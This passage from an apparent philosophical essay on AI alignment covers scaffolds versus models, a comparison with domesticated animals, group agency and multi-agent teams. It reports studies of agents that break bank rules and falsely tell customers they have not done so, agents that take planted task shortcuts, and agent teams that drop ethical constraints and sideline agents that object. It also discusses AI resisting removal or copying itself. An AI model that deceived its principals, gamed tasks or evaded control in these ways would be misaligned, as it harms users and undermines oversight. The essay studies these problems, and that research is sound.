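| The model has to search for the rules | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| As in the second row, with a long customer history added | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| As in the second row, with a second copy of the model checking each action | 93.6% | 89.7% |

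Qwen ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules, a difference of 11.5 points. The scaffold made no detectable difference to DeepSeek-v4.1. The test of whether scaffolds affect models differently fell just short of statistical significance, so this pattern is only suggestive.

An agent's log of actions is better evidence for a verdict on it than its conversation is. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26 percent of violations the agent told the customer it had *not* done the thing it had just done. In those cases, someone who judged the character by its conversation would have taken it for a careful bank clerk, while someone who read the log would have seen that it broke the rules.

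Other kinds of misbehaviour seem to stay with the model when its scaffold changes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents took improper shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. When two models moved from their usual scaffolds to a shared one, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9 to 58.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1 to 67.0 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. In the coding tests of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction often removed the rules against cheating, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost instructions don't explain why it started.

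Huyut also cites a study of six models in which the scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in measured safety. But *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold could alter an agent's measured values about as much as switching to another model family. These results may be compatible, since an agent can hardly follow a bank's rules if its scaffold doesn't include them, but it may habitually take shortcuts whatever the scaffold.

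The right test depends on whether the verdict is about the model or the deployed system. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends trying a model in several scaffolds to judge the model itself. Evaluators judging a deployed system can treat its scaffold as part of what they are measuring. Huyut likewise advises banks to approve a specific combination of model and scaffold.

### Choosing the bearer

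One rule is to choose the part with the most agency. This seems natural if a verdict compares aims, and it favours the agent over the same model without its scaffold. But it also favours a service that includes human overseers over the agent alone, and the company that runs the service over both, because each has more agency than the last. In Yue's case, the largest whole would include Yue, so we would be asking whether she and her agent were jointly aligned with her. Even if we leave out the principal, a verdict on the whole service could hide the part that failed.

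Another approach is to choose the part whose change would fix the fault. Engineers usually think this way, and it worked well for the lost rule. Wang and colleagues wrote a small add-on that collects the user's standing instructions and attaches them to every summary. The add-on preserved over 90 percent of these instructions, compared with 17 percent for ordinary compaction.

But several changes may work. Yue could have prevented the deletions by taking away the delete tool, but that doesn't make the tool responsible for them, just as a lock isn't responsible for a burglary that a better one would have prevented. The answer also depends on which repairs people think of. Huyut's agents kept miscounting the days in a 14-day withdrawal period in all five scaffolds, and Huyut concludes that no scaffold can fix a rule the model can't compute. Presumably a scaffold with a date calculator could.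 Whether we blame the weights or the scaffold then depends on which one was supposed to do the counting.

A third possibility is to choose the part that persists, since we want verdicts to help us predict what will happen next time. The summary that lost Yue's instruction was useful for one session, but the compaction software would go on to write others, which is a good reason to blame the software instead of the summary. However, the weights aren't always the part that persists. An owner might keep the same scaffold, memory files and permissions for years while changing the model every few months. Persistence is also not enough on its own, since Yue's computer persisted too.

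The second and third rules work best together. We can look for repairs that would prevent the fault without making the agent useless, then choose the lasting part whose repair would help in the widest range of cases. The amount of agency matters later, when we decide what kind of verdict to give. If the bearer is compaction software, we can call it misaligned in the behavioural sense, but it would be misleading to suggest that it wanted the emails gone.

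### Whether a verdict passes between part and whole

A language model that only answers prompts can plan a little, but it can't start work or change anything by itself. A scaffold can run commands but has no plans to carry out without a model, so only the two together can pursue a goal for hours.

If agency has a threshold such as Dias Ferreira's minimum, the whole agent can therefore be misaligned even when neither of its parts can be called aligned or misaligned. The partial-application view leads to a milder version of this result. With the invented scores for the six systems, "misaligned" could be at most 0.3 true of the prompt-answering model and at most 0.6 true of the language model agent.

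Chen's experiments show why we can't simply pass a verdict from the whole to a part. Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, using five arbitrary company rules. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Claude acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
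| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

An agent that used GLM both to write summaries and to act on them broke the rule 7 percent of the time. When GLM acted on DeepSeek's summaries, the rate was 53 percent, so GLM's low rate came largely from summaries that retained the rule. Chen concludes that the failures depend on the model that writes the summary and not on the one that acts. That goes a little too far, because DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude when both acted on DeepSeek's summaries. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the smaller differences mean little.

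Such an agent can break the rule without any part of it aiming to. The first model may be trying to write a short account of the task, and the second may be trying to finish the task. A verdict about the agent's behaviour is still correct, but it doesn't show that either model had bad aims.

A verdict on the acting model doesn't automatically apply to the whole agent either. In Huyut's bank, the share of cases with a violation fell from 9.6 percent with the acting model alone to 6.4 percent with a reviewer, even though the reviewer was a copy of the acting model.

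A verdict on the whole applies to a part if the fault remains when we change everything else, as the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* largely did. Conversely, a model's bad tendencies make the agent's behaviour bad if nothing in the scaffold or the service stops them. A model's aims carry over to the agent more easily than its behaviour does. If a model does nearly all of an agent's planning and aims to delete emails, so does the agent, even when a reviewer blocks every attempt. Even if the owner calls the service aligned because no emails disappear, the emails would be at risk if the reviewer were switched off. The owner would have a reason to do that, since Huyut's reviewer also made the agents process about 1.8 times as much text.

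## Domesticated animals as a comparison

The sheepdog is the only one of the six test systems that belongs to a kind people have adapted to their own purposes for thousands of years. They have had considerable success with dogs and other animals. Healey and Pepper (2025), in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, cite an estimate that more than half of the world's people live with a pet. None of these animals can discuss what its owner values. In 2022 the philosopher Luise Müller argued that we should treat AI systems similarly, and that people who want to build moral machines are pursuing the wrong ideal.

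### Dogs, children and moral competence

Müller is interested in societies with "deep agential diversity", where people work alongside agents that differ from them in kind. In her view, AI systems have no moral standing and no well-being that anyone could harm. She thinks they also lack moral agency, which is the capacity to act on moral reasons, bear duties and be responsible for what one does. People differ from one another in how vulnerable they are and how well they reason about morality, but Müller regards these differences as variations within a range, like Rawls's points inside a circle.

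An agent without moral agency can still have moral competence. It can adjust its behaviour to avoid harming or wronging others, but it does so because of training, habit, coercion or manipulation. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting is wrong. Unlike a dog, a person can also ask whether a rule is a good one and try to change it, which is part of what Korsgaard means by self-government.

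Some writers compare AI systems to small children, who also follow rules they don't fully understand and aren't held responsible for most of what they do. Müller thinks this comparison is misleading because we raise children to become full moral agents who will help decide what the rules are. We don't expect this of dogs. The choice of comparison matters in practice because parents, unlike dog owners, are meant to give up their authority eventually.

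Müller also holds that an AI system has to fit the values of the social practice it works in as well as its user's, because it usually acts for one person but affects others. A guard dog that obeys its owner perfectly but bites every visitor would not be aligned in this sense.

### The case against moral machines

Some researchers in machine ethics want to build artificial moral agents. Anderson and Anderson want a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle, and Wallach and Allen want machines that act as if they were moral agents. Müller replies that AI systems will always fall short of human moral agency, because they can't step back from their rules and assess them. Müller thinks getting machines just to follow moral rules may be achievable, but this would leave out the reflection and reform that morality also involves, and the machines would still be different in kind from the people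 around them.

The second half of this dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Müller's domesticated AI would have much the same abilities as the machines Wallach and Allen describe, and Müller agrees that acting according to moral rules is what matters in social life. Engineers could train the same system under either description. The domestication approach differs mainly in holding that people alone decide what the rules are and remain responsible for everything the system does, as owners are for their dogs.

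The first half of the claim depends on what AI systems can do, and Müller was writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Today's models can write a detailed criticism of the rules they work under. Müller could answer that writing a criticism isn't the same as governing oneself by it. That may be right, but it would make the claim much harder to test.

Müller holds that the right rules depend on the system's type, context and relationship with people. A robot that looks after people with dementia needs stricter safeguards than an industrial robot under firm human control, because its users depend on it. The main concern is fairness for a hiring program and avoiding harm for a weapon. Müller therefore doubts that one list of principles could cover all AI. She also opposes fully automating potentially harmful systems, and suggests keeping people in charge of decisions that need real moral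 judgement.

### A difference in kind, with degrees on one side of it

If a sheepdog can be aligned with a shepherd, alignment doesn't require moral agency, and defenders of the threshold view have good reason to set their threshold below it. But a dog plainly has aims of its own, so the comparison doesn't show that alignment requires no agency at all, or help us decide whether a thermostat can be aligned.

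Müller's argument supports gradualism less because it relies on a difference in kind between people and AI systems. But it allows for degrees among AI systems. Müller says the more autonomously a system acts, the more cautious our rules for it should be. This resembles the proportional view, except that the need for caution, rather than the importance of a verdict, increases with autonomy.

### Rowlands on moral reasons

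Müller assumes that animals follow our rules only because we have trained or manipulated them. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that some animals also act for moral reasons. One of his examples is a dog in Chile that wove through highway traffic to drag an unconscious dog to safety.

Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, reconstructs the argument that a dog can act for moral reasons. An emotion can be about something morally important, such as another animal's distress, and it is appropriate only if a certain moral claim is true, for example that the distress is bad. A dog acts for a moral reason if such an emotion reliably responds to distress and moves the dog to help, even if the dog can't think "this is bad" or examine its own motives.

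Rowlands calls such an animal a moral subject, as opposed to a moral agent. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he says that moral subjects are moved by moral considerations but are not responsible for what they do, and that medieval courts were silly to put animals on trial. Moral agency requires understanding one's actions and how to evaluate them. Rowlands accepts that this understanding may come in degrees, so animals might have a very small amount of moral agency. If so, the line between people and animals is less sharp than Müller supposes.

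Delon doubts that there is a stable position between moral agents and other animals. On one popular theory, people are responsible for actions that show good will, ill will or indifference towards others. If the Chilean dog acted out of concern, it seems to deserve some credit. We could deny this by saying responsibility requires reflection or control, but then it is unclear why acting for moral reasons doesn't require them too. Delon concludes that animals are either less moral or more responsible than many defenders of animal morality think.

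We don't have to settle this to judge whether a dog is aligned, but its motives affect what we can expect of it. A dog that leaves the postman alone only because it fears punishment may bite someone the training didn't cover, and a dog that also cares about people is less likely to. But we can't simply extend Rowlands's argument to AI, because it relies on emotions, and people disagree about whether AI systems have any.

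### Tame animals and domesticated populations

Training and breeding are different ways to make dogs safe to live with. *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication* (Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien, 2009) defines taming as changing an individual's behaviour through conditioning. Domestication permanently changes the genes of a bred lineage, so that its members inherit a tendency to tolerate people. A hand-raised tiger is tame but not domesticated. In *What is animal domestication?*, the biologist Greger Larson tells Science News Explores that such an animal might still eat a person, though it is less likely to.

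A Spanish fighting bull is domesticated but not tame, and it may suit its breeder very well because the breeder wants an aggressive animal. Breeding fits animals to the aims of whoever controls it, and those aims may not include everyone's safety.

A trained model resembles both the tiger and the bull in some ways. Its developers train one set of weights, which is more like taming an animal than breeding a population. But the model brings the same dispositions to every conversation, much as animals of one breed share a temperament. After training, the closest thing to taming is an instruction within a conversation, which compaction can erase.

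A verdict on a trained model is therefore similar in scope to a verdict on a domesticated population, but it differs in two ways. Dogs of a gentle breed vary, so one that bites may be an exception, whereas all copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same hidden flaws. A breed also passes its temperament on to its puppies, but a new model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the old one's weights, so developers have to tame it again. The verdict on the old model is then only indirect evidence about the new one.

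Biologists don't agree on what domestication is. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define it as evolution in response to an environment people have created. They place populations on a continuum, from those that thrive only far from people to those that can't sustain themselves without a human environment. They call only the last group "domestic", and they don't consider any population in it more domestic than another. Brookshire (2025) reports that the definition has started a big debate, partly because it includes dogs and bedbugs but excludes horses and pigs.

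Domestication in this sense is not enough for alignment. Bedbugs depend on our buildings but do nothing we want. AI systems likewise depend on data centres that people build and run, but we can infer little from this about whether their aims fit ours.

### The Siberian foxes

The best-known experiment on domestication began in Siberia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding foxes only for tameness. His first foxes were 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the method. Once a pup was a month old, an experimenter regularly offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes reached sexual maturity, the researchers sorted them into three classes by tameness. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit when people handled them, those in the middle class tolerated handling, and those in the highest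 class wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, the researchers had to add an "elite" class for foxes that sought out people and licked them as dogs do.

In recent years, the researchers had let only about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding. The elite class grew as follows, with the figure for the sixth generation from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*:

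| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

The experiment is good evidence that animals can become much better suited to living with people without learning any moral rules. Tameness also varied by degree, both between foxes and between generations. Even the lowest class was tamer than ordinary farm foxes, since its members would eat from a person's hand.

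The fox experiment is not evidence for degrees of agency. An elite fox wants human company more than its ancestors did, but we have no obvious reason to think it is much more or less of an agent. The foxes' abilities may have changed a little, since *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that the domesticated foxes can follow a person's gaze as well as dogs do, but the main change was in how they were disposed to behave around people. The test also covered only one respect in which a fox could be aligned, so a fox that is friendly to its keeper might still kill the keeper's chickens.

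#### Where the foxes came from

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the experiment's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century. In 1928, a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. The Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly, and photographs show people holding and feeding them. Dugatkin writes that the experiment started from effectively wild foxes, but Trut herself had said that the founders were tamer than wild foxes.

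In their critique, Lord and colleagues accept the main result, that the selected foxes inherit differences in behaviour. They argue that Belyaev was selecting from variation that already existed, which would explain the rapid change. Breeders had taken decades to produce the friendly farm foxes he started with, so the striking results he got within ten generations were only part of the change from wild to tame. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and the experiment ended.

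Lord and colleagues also dispute a more famous claim, that selection for tameness alone produced floppy ears, white patches and other traits common in domesticated animals. Some of these traits had already appeared on the Canadian farms. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for such traits too restrictive. This part of the dispute matters little for alignment because it concerns the animals' appearance.

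The foxes' history is a useful warning about AI, though. Training may succeed quickly with one model because that model already had helpful tendencies, and the same training might work less well on a model without them.

### Where the comparison fails

Dogs and people are both social mammals with a long shared evolutionary history, which makes it easier for us to understand what a dog wants and how it will react to food, praise or a raised voice. Driscoll and colleagues add that most successfully domesticated animals were already suited to domestication. The ancestors of farm animals lived in herds and followed a dominant animal, so people could take that animal's place. Looking only at dogs and sheep leaves out the animals that people failed to domesticate.

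AI systems have no such ancestry. Language models may learn some of our concepts from human writing, but they can sound familiar and still go wrong in ways no mammal would. This weakens the inference that training will work on AI because it worked on dogs, but it doesn't affect the claim that a system can be aligned without moral agency.

Animals also have their own interests. A sheepdog can be perfectly aligned with a shepherd who neglects it, so we can't tell from the dog's alignment whether the arrangement is fair to it. Müller thinks we owe moral consideration to animals but not to AI systems, and concludes that we may keep all the benefits of working with AI systems and leave them the burdens. Her conclusion depends on AI systems having no moral standing. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, who all argue that many animals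 and artificial entities will or might deserve much more consideration. If they are right about AI, we have to reject Müller's conclusion but can keep her account of moral competence.

The speed of change is a more practical problem. Dogs have lived with people for more than 14,000 years, which gave people time to learn which animals were dangerous and to develop customs and laws about them. Even the fox experiment produced only one generation a year. Developers can release several models in that time, and each may have abilities that nobody has lived with before. Faster change also lets developers correct mistakes sooner, so it doesn't show that domesticating AI is impossible. But the long safety record of dogs is no reason to feel reassured about a new model.

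The most serious difference is power. A badly trained dog can injure someone, but it can't copy itself, break into a computer or work out how its owner plans to restrain it. We can tolerate some mistakes from animals because people can nearly always regain control. The same is true of many simple AI systems, so the comparison is fairly good for them. It is much weaker for capable agents like those in the July 2026 incident.

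Human control over an animal can weaken even if the animal's nature stays the same. Lord and colleagues found no house cat populations that sustain themselves away from human environments in the cats' original Eurasian range. In Australia, where cats don't face their natural competitors, some populations sustain themselves in remote desert. Similarly, an AI system that is easy to manage in one setting might escape control in another where it has better tools and faces fewer barriers.

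Müller's partial answer is that we may have to ban some AI systems, just as we don't let people keep an animal if the costs are too high and they can't ensure everyone's safety. This is sensible, but a ban on dangerous dogs works because the authorities can take the dog away. If an AI system might resist removal or copy itself elsewhere, they would have to enforce the ban before anyone switched it on.

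## Companies and teams of AI systems as single agents

Many philosophers think that a company is an agent with goals of its own, in addition to the people in it, though we don't usually say this of a shepherd and a sheepdog working together. AI systems increasingly work in teams that resemble companies. If such a team can be an agent, we can ask whether the team is aligned as well as whether its members are.

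### When a group is an agent

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who together developed the theory of group agents, apply the same three conditions to groups as to other agents. A company might meet them with a sales forecast that works as a belief, a profit target that works as a goal, and staff who act on both.

This could be just a manner of speaking. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List quotes Anthony Quinton, who held that when we say the industrial working class is determined to resist a law, we only mean that all or most workers are. List answers with an argument from explanation:

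1. Social scientists can't explain how certain organised groups behave without treating them as agents.
2. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to think that these groups are agents.

One reason to think that firms are agents is that this helps explain what they do, and we believe in gravity for the same sort of reason. Economists suppose that firms pursue profit based on their beliefs about the market, and List thinks this model fits some firms better than it fits any human being.

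The argument doesn't cover every group. If pedestrians in a town centre happen to converge and cause a stampede, we learn nothing by ascribing a goal to the crowd. Workers on strike are better organised and may share an intention, but List holds that each worker is still a separate agent. The same is true of two people carrying a sofa downstairs. A trade union with its own rules, funds and policies would be a better candidate for a single agent.

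The first premise is the weak point, because someone who knew enough about a firm's managers might be able to explain everything the firm does without mentioning its goals. List's reply depends on how groups reach their decisions.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three directors have to decide whether their company should sell its customer data. They agree to sell if and only if the customers have consented and the buyer will keep the data secure.

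| | Have the customers consented? | Is the buyer secure? | Should we sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the board's are not, because by majority vote it accepts both conditions for the sale but rejects the sale. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. No democratic group can guarantee consistent views on connected questions if it always follows the majority on each one.

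The board could vote on the two conditions and use the results to decide whether to sell. It would then sell, although two of the three directors oppose it. According to List, this is why a group's judgements don't reduce to its members' judgements.

Critics reply that the members may vote strategically. Director 2 could block the sale by pretending to doubt that the customers consented. We would then explain the result by what Director 2 wanted, not by what the board judged. The objection is good where members care a lot about the outcome, but List's point still holds for groups whose members answer honestly.

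We can turn this into an alignment case by replacing the directors with three AI agents and adding a third condition, that the sale is legal. The case then has the same pattern as an example List gives about a court. Suppose each agent thinks that a different condition fails and that the other two hold. All three agents would refuse to sell. But each condition gets two votes out of three, so a team that votes on each condition separately will sell. An evaluator who tested the agents separately would find three refusals and might wrongly conclude that the team was safe.

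Voting on the questions does have some merit, though. Suppose each agent answers each question correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Procedure | Chance of selling when all three conditions hold | Chance of selling when exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each question | 72% | 8.3% |
| Vote only on the sale | 52% | 4.5% |

When the team votes on the questions, it makes more of the sales it should, but also nearly twice as many that it shouldn't. A principal who cares most about privacy would want the other procedure. The agents are the same in both rows, so how well the team fits its principal's aims depends partly on the voting rule.

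### A network, a firm and a state

List holds that agents lie on a spectrum, and in *Group Responsibility* he allows that even a thermostat can count as an agent. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, which we can use to tell group agents from groups that only look like them. The table applies these elements to a neighbourhood chat group, a firm and a state, with rough explanations and illustrative entries.

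| Element | Roughly, what it takes | Chat group | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposive flexibility | Pursuing goals as circumstances change | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Individual acquiescence | Members go along with those goals | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Authorizing a voice | Members let someone speak for the group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constructing a voice | What the group says is consistent | No | Mostly | Partly, since ministries disagree |
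| Capacity for commitment | The group can bind itself to what it says | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of these elements seem to come in degrees, so group agency probably does too. For example, two friends who start a business become a group agent gradually.

Suppose all three groups fail the people they should serve. The chat group spreads a false rumour about a newcomer, the firm hides its pollution from its owners, and the state spies on its citizens. On the threshold view, the chat group has no aims to judge, so we can only judge the neighbours who posted the rumour. The firm and the state are both fully misaligned, however much the state's ministries disagree with each other.

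On the proportional view, the rumour hardly matters to how we judge the group, which seems right. But if the firm is more unified than the state, its misalignment matters more than the state's, even though the state can do far more harm. Defenders of the view would again have to weigh danger separately. The threshold view handles the firm and the state better, but it has the same difficulties as before with groups like the two friends' business.

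### Group agents as a kind of AI

List also argues that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. He thinks agency depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. The hardware can be biological, as in an animal, or electronic, as in a robot. In a company it is social, because people follow procedures and pass on information much as the parts of a computer do. If he is right, states and churches are artificial agents too, and people have been trying to align them for as long as they have existed.

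List points out that a company is made up of people, whereas people usually only design an AI system and switch it on. This difference matters a good deal for alignment, because an AI system may not need anyone's cooperation to do harm. A company that wants to poison a river needs employees who are willing to do it, and some of them may refuse or go to the newspapers.

List is mainly interested in responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List expects similar gaps in responsibility when AI systems cause harm that no individual could reasonably have prevented.

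We can't fill such a gap just by blaming whatever caused the harm, because hurricanes cause harm too and aren't responsible for it. List requires a responsible agent to be able to make moral judgements and act on them, to have the information it needs, and to control its choices. A company may meet the first requirement through its compliance department or ethics committee.

He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself meets these conditions or its legal representatives take full responsibility. Insurance or other assets would be available to pay for any harm. Where a responsible system is unrealistic, owners could be strictly liable, meaning they would pay even if they did nothing wrong.

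The first option conflicts with Müller's view that AI systems can't be moral agents, but transferring liability fits it well. Neither option guarantees alignment, because an agent fit to bear responsibility can still choose badly, as people do, and insurance pays for harm only after it has happened.

List notes that Hakli and Mäkelä argue against the moral responsibility of both robots and collective agents. One could support their conclusion by arguing that designers chose an AI system's values, so its moral judgements are not really its own. List's comparison with parents suggests an answer, since parents strongly shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what the children do as adults. The comparison is only partly convincing, because parents can't specify a child's values in advance or retrain an adult who disappoints them.

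A related objection is that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do, and an AI system has no such members. List replies that the mechanism doesn't matter as long as the whole system responds to moral reasons. This reply addresses the lack of members but not the designer's influence. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, regulators would have to rely on liability transfer alone, and people rather than companies would be ultimately responsible.

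### Do teams of language models act as one?

When a team of AI agents does better than a single agent, developers often say that the team is more than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment that tests such claims. Riedl (2025) reports the experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each picked a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

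The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If the target is 45 and everyone picks 5, the total is 50. If everyone then drops to 4, the total is 40, and they can go back and forth forever. They succeed if five of them pick 5 and the other five pick 4.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. A corridor light with a switch at each end is a simple example. The position of one switch doesn't tell us whether the light is on, but the positions of both do. One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the group:

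score = how well the group's current error predicts its next error − the sum of how well each agent's current choice predicts it

A positive score means that the group as a whole carries information about its future that the agents don't carry separately. The score can miss this synergy if the agents duplicate one another's information, because the formula subtracts the same information several times.

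Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, an invented personality for each agent, and such a personality plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. The corrected scores were above zero in all three conditions. However, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual significance test, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance, so the evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups.

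The clearest difference was in the groups whose agents were told to think about the others. These were the only groups in which the choices of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error. Their agents also settled into more distinct roles. Riedl concludes that the instruction can turn a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit. But it didn't significantly raise the success rate, and agents running on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to coordinate.

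These results show that groups of language models can be more or less integrated, but they are weaker evidence of group agency in List's sense. Every agent had the same goal in its instructions, so we can explain what the group did by its members' shared goal, much as we explain a strike. Riedl also cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition and can arise in systems as simple as a spreading contagion. Conversely, a firm in which one director makes every decision might be an agent despite having little synergy.

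A group can also reach an outcome its members don't want without being an agent. The research group NERDS (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of language models repeatedly chose words and earned a reward when their words matched. The models saw only their own recent rounds and didn't know they belonged to a population. Some populations settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two models to about ten thousand. NERDS calls this collective misalignment. The term makes sense as a description of the outcome, but there is no reason to think that the population wanted the word.

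### Do teams behave worse than their members?

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had the same model do 12 tasks both alone and as a team. In ten tasks it acted as a consultancy, advising clients on matters such as how to raise a bank's profits. In the other two it wrote software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In every task, worse conduct could bring better business results. For example, fake news stories attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

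With Claude Opus 4.1, teams got better business results on average but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely, or did worse on a substitute measure such as missed sepsis cases. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, which explained part of the difference, but a gap of 2.27 points remained without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

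A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap on some tasks but not on others. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap between their ethics scores when working alone and in a team. GPT-4.1 scored low in both settings, so a small gap doesn't always mean that a team behaves ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) also found no clear relationship between a model's capability and the size of its gap. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

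#### Why the teams did worse

Dividing the work seems to have been part of the problem. An agent that only had to project a client's revenue tended not to consider who might get hurt, while a single agent could see the whole problem. Reviewers often approved a colleague's work after running the existing tests. Jones attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves overall safety to someone else. The ferry company may have had a similar problem.

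When some agents in the consultancy teams raised ethical concerns or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. This also looks more like the behaviour of a group agent, because the team kept pursuing its goal after losing members, and such persistence makes it useful to ascribe goals to a system. But each remaining agent had the same business goal in its own instructions, so we can explain the persistence without a group agent. A better test would be whether a team keeps a policy that none of its current members individually favours.

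Whichever explanation is right, the teams were misaligned in the behavioural sense, but a team losing an ethical constraint is weak evidence that it had bad aims.

Jones found that asking agents to criticise one another's work, or to coordinate in a group chat, didn't reliably help. Two other changes brought teams back to the standard of a single agent: making an agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements. These resemble the compliance procedures that List wants powerful organisations to have. They worked without retraining the members, which suggests that the fault lay largely in how the teams were organised.

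#### Teams with several principals

In the teams of consultants and programmers, everyone worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the users as a group did worse when each had their own agent than when one agent served them all. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew.

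A team like this has no single principal. An agent that secures most of the budget for its own user may be well aligned with that user and still leave the group worse off. Stating the priorities clearly and appointing a leader helped with the shared budget and gave the team something closer to a common aim. A team needs a common aim before we can say whether the team as a whole is aligned with it.

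Whether a team can be judged as a single agent also depends on how its members treat one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can use each other as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. If one agent uses all the others as tools, judging the team's aims may amount to little more than judging that agent. A team of peers may have no overall aim to judge.

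### The automated firm

Some researchers imagine a firm that consists entirely of AI agents and claim that it could be aligned and misaligned at once, depending on what kind of agent we take it to be. They compare it to an ant colony, which an economist can describe as a market, a biologist as a single organism and a cognitive scientist as a system that processes information. For the firm, the different descriptions would give results like these:

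| The firm as | What we compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An economic actor | Its owners' wish for lawful profits | Aligned |
| A decision-maker | The objective its programmers gave it | Aligned |
| One of several rivals in a race | The public's interest in safety | Misaligned |
| A living system | What it needs to survive a shock | Fragile |

All four verdicts could be true together. Most of the disagreement comes from the differences in the middle column. The owners, the programmers and the public are different principals, so the verdicts can differ even if the firm is only one kind of agent. Fragility is misalignment only if some principal wants the firm to last.

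The kind of agency matters more if we hold the principal fixed. Suppose the owners want the highest total profit. A firm that is a single agent has an overall aim that we can compare with theirs, but a firm that is really a market, with each AI agent pursuing its own budget, may have none. On the threshold view, such a firm would then be neither aligned nor misaligned as a whole, although each agent inside it could be either.

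The two descriptions also lead to different predictions, so the choice between them need not be a matter of perspective. Suppose the firm would make more money if it closed its warehouse. If the firm acts as a single agent, the agent that runs the warehouse would help to close it. If the firm is a market of separate agents, that agent would fight to keep its budget, and the owners would need to change what the firm rewards each agent for, since a better mission statement would achieve very little.
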